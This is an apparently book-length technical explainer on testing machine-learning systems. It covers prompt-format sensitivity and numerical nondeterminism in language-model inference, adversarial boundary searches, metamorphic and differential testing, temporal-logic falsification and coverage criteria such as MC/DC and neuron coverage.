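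Those networks were small, and the method becomes much less useful as networks get deeper. If each layer doubled the width of the intervals, 30 layers would make them about a billion times wider. The small transformers in the 2025 verification competition share their basic architecture with most language models, but most of the models discussed below have billions of parameters.

Generated text is even harder to verify. A verifier has to prove that all 60 million prompts lead to the same first token, then the same second token, and so on, so a 100-token answer needs 100 proofs. This requirement is also too strict, since a harmless change from "big" to "large" in the answer would violate it. Certificates based on random edits scale better because they only require running the model.

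### Sensitivity to the format of a prompt

When testers have no proof, they measure how much accuracy changes when they reword or reformat a prompt. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) describes FormatSpread, which Sclar and colleagues (2023) built to measure how much accuracy varies between equivalent prompts that differ in details such as punctuation, spacing and capitals. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) reports that format alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on openly available models such as Llama.

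Later work examined the effect of prompt wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a study by Mizrahi and colleagues that covered 6.5 million instances, 20 models and 39 tasks. Paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' scores and ranking, so a comparison based on one prompt may favour the wrong model. The review also cites Cao and colleagues, who found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best.

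The gap between the best and worst wordings depends on whether the tester picks them once for the whole test or separately for each question. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly with one wording and only the other half correctly with a second wording. Each wording scores 50%, so the gap is zero. Picking the best and worst wording for each question gives scores of 100% and 0%. Both results are correct, but the first describes average accuracy and the second describes how easily individual answers change.

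Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the program that marks the answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks with five kinds of prompt wrapper, the instructions that tell a model how to lay out its answer. It padded the prompts to the same number of characters to reduce the effect of length. Across 140,000 outputs, the wrapper affected accuracy much more for some models than for others. Much of the effect came from whether the marking program could find the answer in the output. If a model is right 90% of the time but the program cannot read 30% of its answers, its measured accuracy may fall to 63% even though it is still right 90% of the time. The unreadable answers are a real failure when software has to read them automatically, but they are a measurement error when the aim is to test how often the model is right.

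*Format Sensitivity Index* also reports a version of its measure that depends less on average accuracy. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which analysed 132,000 prompt variations, likewise links a prompt's stability to its average performance. Part of any such link is arithmetic, because a more accurate prompt has less room to vary. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong result is 0.5 when the model is right half the time but 0.3 when it is right 90% of the time.

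The evidence that newer models are steadier is mixed. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews a study of 11 classification tasks in which larger models were more robust and adding worked examples to the prompt could help. But it cites other evidence that even strong open models perform much worse with their worst prompt wording, which is often hard to predict. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, models trained to follow instructions still lose accuracy on valid phrasings they did not see in training. The order of the worked examples may matter less than it used to. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a finding that long-context models become much less sensitive to order when the prompt contains hundreds of examples.

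These findings mostly concern a model's size and how people prompt it, not how recent it is. Several of the models the reviews name, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are generations old, so I would not assume that a current model is steady without testing it on the formats its users will send.

### When a token flips

Even an unchanged prompt can produce a different answer. If numerical variation can move each token's score by at most e, the top two tokens cannot change places when their scores differ by more than 2e. If the gap is smaller, rounding may determine which token the program outputs.

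*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports such a flip between repeated runs of the model Qwen3-8B on the same prompt. At step 280, one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of two tokens and changed the rest of the answer. BF16, a 16-bit format common for running language models, keeps so few digits that 0.125 is the smallest possible change for a number of this size.

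*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fits the same pattern. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The ratio of the two probabilities in the first run is 1.133, or e^0.125, so the words' scores differed by 0.125 in that run and were nearly equal in the second.

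The longer the answer, the more likely it is to contain at least one flip. If each token has a 0.001 chance of flipping, that likelihood is under 10% over 100 tokens, 63% over 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1,000), and nearly 100% over 10,000. This calculation assumes that flips are independent and equally likely at every token, but in practice the risk is concentrated at near-ties. If one token in 20 is a near-tie with a 2% chance of flipping and the others never flip, the average chance per token is still 0.001.

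### Greedy decoding on different hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested whether greedy decoding, which involves no random draws, gives the same answer every time. They gave mathematics and programming problems to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests, and tested every set-up in three number formats. The table shows the results on 500 mathematics problems for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out long chains of intermediate steps.

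| Format | Fraction bits | Standard deviation of accuracy | Average standard deviation of answer length | Problems with differing answers | Average position of first difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 1.04 points | 2,774 tokens | 99.6% | Token 65 |
| FP16 | 10 | 1.12 points | 2,090 tokens | 86.0% | Token 395 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.12 points | 139 tokens | 5.8% | Token 1,826 |

In BF16, the text almost always differed between set-ups, but accuracy changed by only about a point because many different texts lead to the same final answer. The first difference appeared at token 65 on average. If the chance of a split were the same at every token, the chance that at least one of the 12 runs diverges would be about 1.5% per token. The 0.001 in the calculation above is therefore not too high for a comparison across many set-ups.

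On a harder set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy in BF16 was 9.15 points, and the standard deviation of its answer length was over 9,000 tokens. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the deviation in accuracy amounts to fewer than three problems. In six set-ups on one type of GPU, the model solved exactly 13 of the 30 problems every time in FP32, but between 11 and 16 in BF16. A researcher who compared two models with one run each could easily mistake a difference of this size for progress.

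Numerical differences can also change the answer under random sampling, even when the random seed is fixed. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging many runs and reporting error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run.

Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. LayerCast, the proposed remedy, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because every calculation still runs in FP32. It was almost as consistent as full FP32, with answers differing on fewer than 3.4% of problems. It also solved exactly 13 of the 30 competition problems in all six set-ups.

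More digits make flips rarer but do not eliminate them. Even in FP32, the two reasoning models gave differing answers on 24% and 30% of the hardest programming problems. Those answers are long, so there are many chances for a near-tie.

### Variation in token probabilities

Variation between runs shows up in a model's text only when it changes which token is chosen. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the token probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four models on four types of GPU, placing each test prompt in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16 with randomly chosen questions. They repeated each test 50 times and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step, stopping where any two runs chose different tokens.

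About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation was largest for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 and very small near 0 and 1. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, so the difference comes from softmax. With only two possible tokens, adding 0.125 to one token's score raises its probability from 50% to 53.1%, but from 99% to only 99.1%.

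The variation was similar across the four models and GPUs, and across versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models give less consistent answers because more of their token choices are close or their answers are longer, not because their arithmetic is noisier. They suggest a tester might estimate the risk from a single run by looking for tokens with middling probabilities. The experiments used BF16 on single GPUs, so the result may not hold for models spread across many GPUs.

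Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found slightly less. These results may not conflict, because the studies varied different things. Fu and colleagues changed the other prompts in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues changed the type and number of GPUs and held the batch size fixed. A tester can't use either result to determine which batch size is safe.

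### Server load and batch-invariant computation

Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation partly to parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this. On a GPU, the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results 1,000 times in a row. The model's outputs vary instead with the server's load, because a busy server puts more requests in each batch and the batch size affects how the GPU divides its sums.

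For example, when a server has many requests, one GPU core may add up all the numbers for one request. When it has few, the GPU may split the same sum among four cores and then add the four partial results. The order of addition differs, so the rounding can differ. Users can't control how many other people are using the server, so the output seems random to them.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 different completions. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 runs. At the next token, the runs split, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

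Batch-invariant kernels fix this. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, the standard software served 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, while the first version of the kernels took 55 seconds and an improved version took 42.

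Batch size is the main cause of varying results, but not the only one. Qi and colleagues found that a standard attention library gave varying results on one type of GPU even when the prompt ran alone, and that disabling the library made the results identical. Before attributing variation to batch size, a tester therefore has to check that the software gives the same result each time it runs the same request alone.

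Other requests can change what a system does, not just how it phrases an answer. In tests by Qi and colleagues, altering the batch layout changed the generated function call for 2 of 188 queries. A function call is an instruction to other software, so such a change could make an agent take a different action. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

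LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's deterministic mode, which builds on work by Thinking Machines Lab. In such systems, one request that needs repeatable output can slow down the others. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one such request forced the whole batch through slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

Several later methods reduce this slowdown by running the fast kernels under fixed conditions. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that each stage of the computation always has the same shape. Qi and colleagues found that their own version of this approach took more than three times as long as ordinary batching. Their method instead gives each prompt a row of fixed width and keeps the number of rows constant, so the other prompts cannot change the shape. It took less than 1% longer than standard PyTorch batching and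 was more than twice as fast as the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another popular serving program. But it guarantees the same answer only if the batch size and set-up stay the same.

Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the serving program switches between them as the batch grows. Two kernels that compute the same sum may not agree exactly, and it is impossible to tell from the source code whether they will. In one case, two versions disagreed on 31 of 32 values, while in another, 18 versions agreed on every bit. Their tool, Detent, analyses the program that selects the kernels and fixes the few values that let the batch influence the selection. In their tests, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. Detent guarantees batch-invariant results only if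 the user supplies kernels that really are batch-invariant and the fixed values stay the same.

### Accepting small numerical differences

A customer who pays a company to run a model may want to check that the company ran the agreed model. Requiring identical outputs is impractical if they have different hardware. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether the numbers inside the network agree within a tolerance.

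The company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its result, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the calculation. If the two results differ too much, the two sides compare smaller and smaller parts of the network until they narrow the disagreement to one operation. A worst-case rounding bound or a committee vote then settles the dispute. The committee uses thresholds that the team measured on several types of GPU, which were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds for transformers. No attack that the team tried got past these thresholds, while up to 2.4% succeeded against the worst-case bounds alone on one language model. The recording added 0.3% to that model's running time, not counting the time anyone spends repeating the calculation.

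The method requires public weights and an honest majority on the committee. It also cannot make every token repeatable, because when the top tokens are nearly tied, two honest machines may stay within the tolerance and still select different ones.

### What a tester learns from repeated answers

Running the same prompt 1,000 times on a deterministic server confirms that the software repeats itself, but gives no more information about the model than running it once. On an ordinary server, repeated runs at different loads provide evidence about how stable the answer is, but a few runs may not be enough. At the rates Thinking Machines Lab observed, a tester would have a 92% chance of seeing only "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace in ten independent runs.

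Neither result shows that the answer is correct or that the model is robust at that prompt. A deterministic server can repeat a wrong answer every time. Changing a word to a synonym or adding a space creates a different input, which may get a different answer even if repeating either prompt never changes its answer.

Determinism is still useful because it makes the output a function of the input again. If a tester specifies five prompt formats, running each one once shows whether the answer changes between them. The result holds only for that server configuration and may change with a new GPU type or software version. Without determinism, the tester has to run each format repeatedly and could still miss a rare answer.

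## Searching for inputs that flip the output

A tester who cannot prove that an output stays the same can still look for an input that changes it. One such input refutes the specification, because anyone can rerun it and see the failure. Finding none is weak evidence that the specification holds. If a program fails only for inputs between 0.37 and 0.38, 100 random tests between 0 and 1 have a 37% chance of missing the failure. Directed searches can miss failures too. On the web spam model above, the attack found a change about 35 times larger than the exact minimum. Robustness testing is therefore verification in the software engineer's sense, but it can only show that a system violates its specification.

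### When the slope is zero

Searches on neural networks usually follow the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input. For the step function that jumps at 0.37, the slope is zero everywhere except at 0.37, where it is undefined. A gradient search that starts at 0.2 has no direction to move in, so it stays there. The same happens on every constant piece of a tree ensemble and on any classifier that gives the tester only its labels.

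A surrogate gradient is the slope of a smooth function used in place of the step. The tester can follow the slope of the sigmoid used earlier, where k sets the steepness. With k = 10, the slope at 0.2 is 1.3, which points the search towards the threshold. With k = 1,000, the sigmoid matches the step much more closely, but its slope at 0.2 is below 10^(−70), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. A useful stand-in therefore has to be a fairly poor copy of the step. If the tester cannot see the threshold, they can use a smooth model trained on the system's answers. With either stand-in, the tester has to rerun every flip on the real system, because a continuous function is wrong by at least half the jump somewhere.

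If the system reveals its scores, the tester can search without slopes. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes LocalSearch, a method by Narodytska and colleagues for image classifiers. It changes a few pixels of an image in many ways, keeps the version with the lowest probability for the original label, and repeats until the label changes. This works only while some small change alters the score, because all the versions tie where the score is constant.

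### Bisection

Bisection needs only two inputs with different outputs. It repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half whose endpoints have different outputs. The step function returns 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so the search can start with the whole interval from 0 to 1.

| Halving | Input tested | Output | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
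| 3 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0 | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.34375 | 0 | 0.34375 to 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.35938 | 0 | 0.35938 to 0.375 |
| 7 | 0.36719 | 0 | 0.36719 to 0.375 |
| 8 | 0.37109 | 1 | 0.36719 to 0.37109 |
| 9 | 0.36914 | 0 | 0.36914 to 0.37109 |
| 10 | 0.37012 | 1 | 0.36914 to 0.37012 |

Ten halvings shrink the interval to 1/1,024 of its width, so they locate the jump to within 0.001.

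With several inputs, bisection searches along the line between two points, and the flip it finds may be far from the nearest one. The loan tree above, which requires an income of at least 3 and a debt below 2, refuses an applicant with an income of 2.6 and a debt of 2.7 and approves one with an income of 6 and a debt of 0.7. The decision flips 35% of the way from the first applicant to the second, at an income of 3.79 and a debt of 2. This raises income by 1.19, although raising it by 0.4 and lowering debt by just over 0.7 would be enough.

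### Searches that see only labels

A tester often has just one input and its label, and must find a second input with a different label before bisecting. *Boundary on the Table* (2025), which attacks models of tabular data, makes random changes to the input and enlarges them until the label flips. It then bisects between the last input with the old label and the first with the new one.

The next task is to move along the boundary towards the original input. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from an input that already has a different label. It proposes small random steps, rejects those that restore the original label, and gradually moves closer to the original input. On standard image tasks, it found changes about as small as gradient-based attacks did.

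HopSkipJumpAttack estimates a direction across the boundary before it moves. From a point on the boundary, it tests many small random steps, adds up those that give the new label and subtracts those that give the old one. The parts of the steps that run along the boundary tend to cancel, so the total points across it. The search moves in that direction, then bisects back towards the original input. In the loan example, the boundary at a debt of 2 is flat, so the estimated direction is towards less debt. The search moves to an income of 3.79 and a debt of 1.5, then bisects back towards the applicant and finds a flip at an income of 3.29 and a debt of 2. The largest change is now 0.7, the true minimum.

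Other methods use a semicircle whose diameter joins the original input to the current boundary point. If the boundary is flat and the semicircle lies in the right plane, the two meet at the boundary point closest to the original input. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) tentatively describes two methods built on this idea, CGBA and CGBA-H, as the state of the art. Tree models have boundaries with square corners, so the idea can fail where two thresholds meet.

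In all these searches, most of the computation goes to running the model. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), locating the boundary to within 0.001 usually takes about 20 queries per direction. The paper's method tests two directions at the same distance and, if only one flips the label, drops the other without locating its boundary. *Triangle Attack* (2021) goes further and does not return to the boundary at each step. Adding bisection to every step lowered its success rate, because each bisection used queries that could have gone to new steps.

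An evolutionary search keeps a population of inputs, makes altered copies and retains the best. Once some inputs flip the label, it can rank them by their distance from the original. Until then, every candidate has the same label, so the search has no basis for ranking them and amounts to random guessing.

### The program derivative

The searches above start from one input and look for a nearby flip. Boundary value analysis, a standard software-testing technique, instead looks for all the places where a program's behaviour changes, since programmers often put a limit one step too high or too low. Traditionally, the tester gets those places from the specification. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) proposes finding the boundaries in the running program and then comparing them with the intended boundaries.

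To do this automatically, a search needs a measure of how sharply the output changes. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, proposed dividing the distance between two outputs by the distance between their inputs:

PDQ(a, b) = d_out(P(a), P(b)) / d_in(a, b).

The program derivative at an input a is the distance between the outputs for a and its closest neighboring input, divided by the distance between those two inputs. For numbers, subtraction can serve as the distance. For other data, Feldt and Dobslaw suggest a compression distance, which is small when two items compressed together take up little more space than one. A Lipschitz bound limits this same quotient. Proving such a bound means showing that the quotient never exceeds it, while the search looks for inputs that make the quotient as large as possible.

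For example, a date checker might return "valid" or "invalid", with output distance equal to the difference in length between the words, which have five and seven letters. For 27 and 28 February 2021, both outputs are "valid", so the quotient of output distance to input distance is 0. For 28 and 29 February, the outputs differ by 2 and the inputs by one day, so the quotient is 2. For 28 and 31 February, the inputs are three days apart, so the quotient is 2/3. Searching for high quotients therefore favors the pair closest to the boundary. In 2024, a leap year, the high value should move to 29 and 30 February. It would stay at 28 and 29 February if the checker ignored leap years, which would reveal the error.

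The result depends heavily on the choice of distance. If the checker returned "pass" and "fail", the quotient would be 0 everywhere because both words have four letters.

In *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022), Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto presented AutoBVA, a tool based on the quotient, with output distance measured as the difference in length. They warned that the quotient might also be flat within a region of similar behaviour, so a search that climbs towards higher values could get stuck before reaching the region's edge. They therefore compared two simple strategies. One samples random inputs and tests their immediate neighbours. The other takes larger and larger steps from a random input until the behaviour changes, then bisects to locate the boundary.

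In ten minutes on the date constructor in the programming language Julia, the first strategy found an average of 4,352 boundary pairs and the second found 897. But many pairs showed the same boundary. When the team grouped similar pairs into 11 clusters, the first strategy covered an average of 5 and the second 7.5. Only the second found a boundary at a year of about 757 trillion, where the constructor returns dates unrelated to the input and adding one year reverses the sign.

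The tool also tested a widely copied function that converts a byte count into readable text. It correctly located the change from "999.9 kB" to "1.0 MB" at 999,950 bytes. It found that the function has no unit above the exabyte, so the output reaches "1000.0 EB" and one more byte crashes the program. None of the programs had a formal specification, so the team could not say for certain which of these behaviours were faults.

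A program that classifies people by body mass index shows how crude the length distance is. At a height of 29 centimetres, going from 1 to 2 kilograms changes the class from "Underweight" to "Overweight", skipping the normal range. The quotient is only 1, because the two labels differ in length by one letter. The unremarkable change from "Obese" to "Severely obese" has a quotient of 9. AutoBVA still reported both changes, because it kept every pair with a quotient above zero and relied on clustering to sort them.

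A later tool, *SETBVE* (2026), searches directly for varied boundary pairs. It sorts the pairs it finds into an archive, with a separate slot for each combination of input and output features. On the date constructor, versions of SETBVE filled about 52% to 80% of the slots that at least one run had filled, while AutoBVA filled about 5%. This comparison favours SETBVE because its developers designed it to fill those slots.

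### Metamorphic testing

Finding a flip does not show which output is right, and for many AI systems nobody has a list of correct answers. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, so checking it does not require such a list. For example, a lender may not know who deserves a loan, but can require that raising an applicant's income never turns an approval into a refusal. The two-tree lending model above violates this relation because it approves an income of 4.9 and refuses 5.05, whatever the right decision is for either applicant.

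*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied the method to language models. The team collected 191 relations from earlier research, covering 24 tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering, and implemented 36 of the relations in a tool called LLMorph. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), the experiments consisted of 561,267 test executions on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports a rate of 80% for the relation violated most often. All three models are generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

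The team checked 937 of the violations by hand and judged about 62% to be real failures and the rest false alarms. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. If the checked violations were typical of the rest, the real failure rate would be about 11% instead of 18%. Some relations were vague. For example, one requires replacing keywords with unrelated terms, but a program cannot always determine which words are keywords or which terms are unrelated. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms came from the similarity score that the tool used to compare answers.

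Rerunning the failures didn't separate the real ones from the false alarms. The team reran all 99,099 violations nine times. Counting the first run, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten. The team concludes that the violations are not artefacts of the models' randomness, which is fair for most of them but not for the 38% that failed in half the runs or fewer. Among the violations checked by hand, 21% of the real failures and 23% of the false alarms recurred every time, so a violation that always recurs may still come from a badly chosen relation rather than a bad model.

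Language models can also write the relations. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) uses these models to add metamorphic checks to fuzzing, which runs a program on many randomly altered inputs. One check for a parser of YAML, a format for configuration files, looked correct but raised a false alarm because its relation does not hold for block scalars, passages of text that follow a ">" or "|". The team gave ChatGPT this explanation and an example and asked it to repair the check. The new version mostly handled inputs that resembled the example and still raised false alarms on others.

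### Differential testing

Differential testing gives the same input to two systems that should do the same job and looks for disagreements. The quantized classifier above, for example, gave a different label from the original classifier, so a tester could tell that at least one of them was wrong without knowing the correct label.

The number of false alarms in a differential test depends on what the tester counts as a disagreement. Yuan and colleagues in effect ran such a test when they gave a language model the same 500 mathematics problems on different hardware. In BF16, the text of its answers almost always differed, but its accuracy barely changed. A tester comparing the full text would have to investigate nearly every problem, but would find far fewer differences by comparing only the final answers.

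Agreement can be equally misleading. Suppose two binary classifiers are each right on 90% of inputs. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of inputs and are both wrong on 1%. If they learned the same mistakes from the same training data, they never disagree and are both wrong on 10%.

### Graded temporal requirements

A run of a controller produces a record of temperatures or speeds over time, and the specification may determine only whether that record passes. A pass gives a search no more guidance than an unchanged label. Signal temporal logic, a language for requirements about such records, allows a graded score instead. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (2018) defines the score for a requirement of the form x > c as the margin x − c. If x has to exceed c only at some moment in a time window, the score is the largest margin in the window. If x has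 to exceed c throughout the window, the score is the smallest margin. A negative score means that the run violates the requirement.

Suppose a boiler's temperature peaks at 60 + 30u degrees, where u is the heater setting between 0 and 1, and must always stay below 100. The score is 100 minus the peak, or 40 − 30u. Runs at settings of 0.2 and 0.6 both pass, but the score drops from 34 to 22, so the search tries higher settings next. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) describes this kind of hill climbing and notes that the tester only has to observe the system's inputs and outputs.

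When a requirement joins two conditions with "and", its score is the smaller of their two scores, so changes in the larger one may not affect it. With margins of 20 degrees and 0.5 bar of pressure, the score is 0.5, and it would stay at 0.5 if the temperature margin shrank to 1 degree. The tester should therefore first put both margins on a comparable scale.

### Where the score jumps

Computing the score adds no jumps when every condition has a margin like x − c. If the temperatures in two runs never differ by more than r, their scores differ by at most r, because taking a maximum or minimum cannot magnify a difference. But the score still jumps wherever a tiny change in the input puts the system into a different mode and changes the whole record.

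Suppose the boiler goes into standby at settings below 0.05, which turns off the pump and lets the temperature reach 105. At that threshold, the score drops from 38.5 to −5. A search that starts at 0.2 follows the slope away from the threshold and stops at the maximum setting, where the score is 10, without finding the failure.

Yes-or-no signals cause jumps too. If a pump must start within 5 seconds and its signal is either 0 or 1, a start at 4.99 seconds passes and a start at 5.01 fails. A score based on time, such as how long before the deadline the event occurs, changes gradually here, from 0.01 seconds early to 0.01 seconds late. But it can jump when a signal barely reaches its threshold. Suppose the temperature must exceed 80 degrees within 5 seconds, and it peaks at 80.1 after 2 seconds. The event occurs about 3 seconds early, but if the peak falls to 79.9, it doesn't occur. A score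 based on how far the temperature exceeds 80 degrees only moves from 0.1 to −0.1.

A tester who knows the system's modes can run a separate search in each. The first test in the boiler's standby mode would fail. If nobody has listed the modes, the tester can restart the search from random settings. Each restart has a 5% chance of landing in standby, so 50 restarts have a 92% chance of finding the failure.

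## Coverage criteria: how much of a system a test suite has exercised

A coverage criterion specifies the parts or behaviours of a system that a test suite should exercise, and the suite's score is the share it has exercised. The boiler search that began at a setting of 0.2 never tried the standby mode, where the failure was. If the controller's code has a separate branch for standby, a coverage report would have listed that branch as unexecuted. Even a full score does not show that the outputs were right. The tester still has to compare them with a specification, so coverage supports verification in the software engineer's sense but cannot replace it.

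### Statements, branches and conditions

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Suppose a program sets a fee to 0 and then changes it to 5 if the payment exceeds 100. One test with a payment of 150 executes every statement, but it does not check what the program does when the payment is 100 or less. Branch coverage counts both outcomes of every decision, so full branch coverage also requires a test of that case.

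Many decisions combine several conditions. Suppose an alarm should sound when (A and B) or C is true. Testing with all three conditions true and then with all three false gives full branch coverage, but would not reveal that a programmer had left out B. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Four tests are enough:

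| Test | A | B | C | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Sounds |
| FTF | False | True | False | Silent |
| TFF | True | False | False | Silent |
| TFT | True | False | True | Sounds |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the alarm sounds for only one of them, so A independently affects the result. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT for C. Testing every combination would take eight tests instead of these four. With ten conditions, MC/DC can take as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

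MC/DC can still miss mistakes. If the programmer mistakenly writes A and (B or C), all four tests pass and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty version. The two formulas differ only when A is false and C is true, which none of the four tests covers. A tester who showed C's effect with FTF and FTT instead would find the error.

DO-178C, the standard aviation regulators use to approve airborne software, sets the required coverage according to the worst effect a failure could have. Developers must achieve MC/DC if a failure could be catastrophic, decision coverage (similar to branch coverage) if it could be hazardous, and only statement coverage if it could be major. They write their tests from the requirements, not the code, and use coverage to find what those tests missed. A branch that never ran may mean a missing test, a missing requirement or code with no purpose.

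### Branches and jumps

Branch coverage suits discontinuous software because the output of a program that only adds, multiplies and branches can jump only at a branch. Covering every branch puts at least one test on each side of every threshold. For the step at 0.37, tests at 0.2 and 0.8 cover both branches, and a boundary search can then check that the threshold is in the right place.

Coverage also helps when the test outputs don't reveal that a behavior was missed. If a program outputs 1 only for inputs between 0.37 and 0.38, ten evenly spaced tests from 0 to 1 will miss that range, but the coverage report will show that a branch never ran.

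Covering branches is much easier than covering paths. Ten if-statements in a row have 20 outcomes, which two tests may cover, but up to 1,024 paths, and a failure may occur on only one of them. One test also cannot verify the output for every input that follows a path, unless the output there is constant or has a known Lipschitz bound. Coverage tools measure only existing code, so they cannot report a branch the programmer forgot to write, such as one for leap years.

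Coverage may also be a poor predictor of how many faults a suite will find. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of ordinary software by Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), which found no strong correlation between a suite's coverage and its effectiveness.

### Combinations of settings

Some failures occur only when two settings have particular values together. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can include all four combinations of every pair of settings.

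Six tests can cover all four on/off combinations for every pair of ten settings. In the first test, all ten settings are off. Each setting is on in three of the other five tests and off in the remaining two. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five, so each setting can have a different set of three. For any pair of settings, the first test has both off. Their two sets of three must share at least one test, which has both on. Because the sets differ, each also includes a test that the other lacks, so one test has only the first setting of the pair on and another has only the second on.

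The six tests cover 180 combinations of two settings, but they cannot cover every combination of three, because three settings have eight combinations and six tests can include at most six of them. Pairwise coverage is therefore enough only if no failure depends on more than two settings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo made this kind of assumption explicit.

### Counting active neurons

A neural network usually runs the same arithmetic for every input, so a single image may execute every statement of its code. Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017 with a tool called DeepXplore, counts active neurons instead. For a test suite T and an activation threshold t,

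NC(T, t) = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons).

Ma and colleagues proposed a finer family of criteria, DeepGauge, in 2018. Most of them start by recording the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides that range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC = (sections reached) / (k × all neurons).

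Two other criteria count outputs outside the training range. Let U be the number of neurons that exceed their highest training output for at least one test, and L the number that fall below their lowest. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) are

NBC = (U + L) / (2 × all neurons) and SNAC = U / (all neurons).

Suppose a network has a single neuron, with training outputs from 0 to 10, and four tests give outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. With k = 5, the tests reach two of the five sections, so KMNC is 40%. The output of 12 is above the upper boundary and no output is below the lower one, so NBC is 50% and SNAC is 100%.

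Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) point out in *DeepGini* that every individual test has the same top-k coverage, because each test counts exactly k neurons per layer. About 1% of the tests in a set can reach the maximum top-k coverage of the whole set, so the criterion can't be used to rank the remaining tests.

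### Effects between neurons, surprise and spread

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to neural networks. In their sign-sign coverage, a neuron *a* in one layer and a neuron *b* in the next form a covered pair if both change sign between two tests while every other neuron in *a*'s layer keeps its sign. The comparison resembles that between TTF and FTF, but it is weaker evidence that *a* caused the change, because the other neurons can change a great deal without changing sign, whereas a condition can only be true or false. Checking for covered pairs also takes a lot of computation, since 5,000 tests make about 12.5 million pairs of tests to compare.

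Combinatorial coverage can also be applied to neural networks by counting the on-off combinations of neurons within a layer. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 2 million on-off combinations for pairs of neurons and 1.3 billion for triples.

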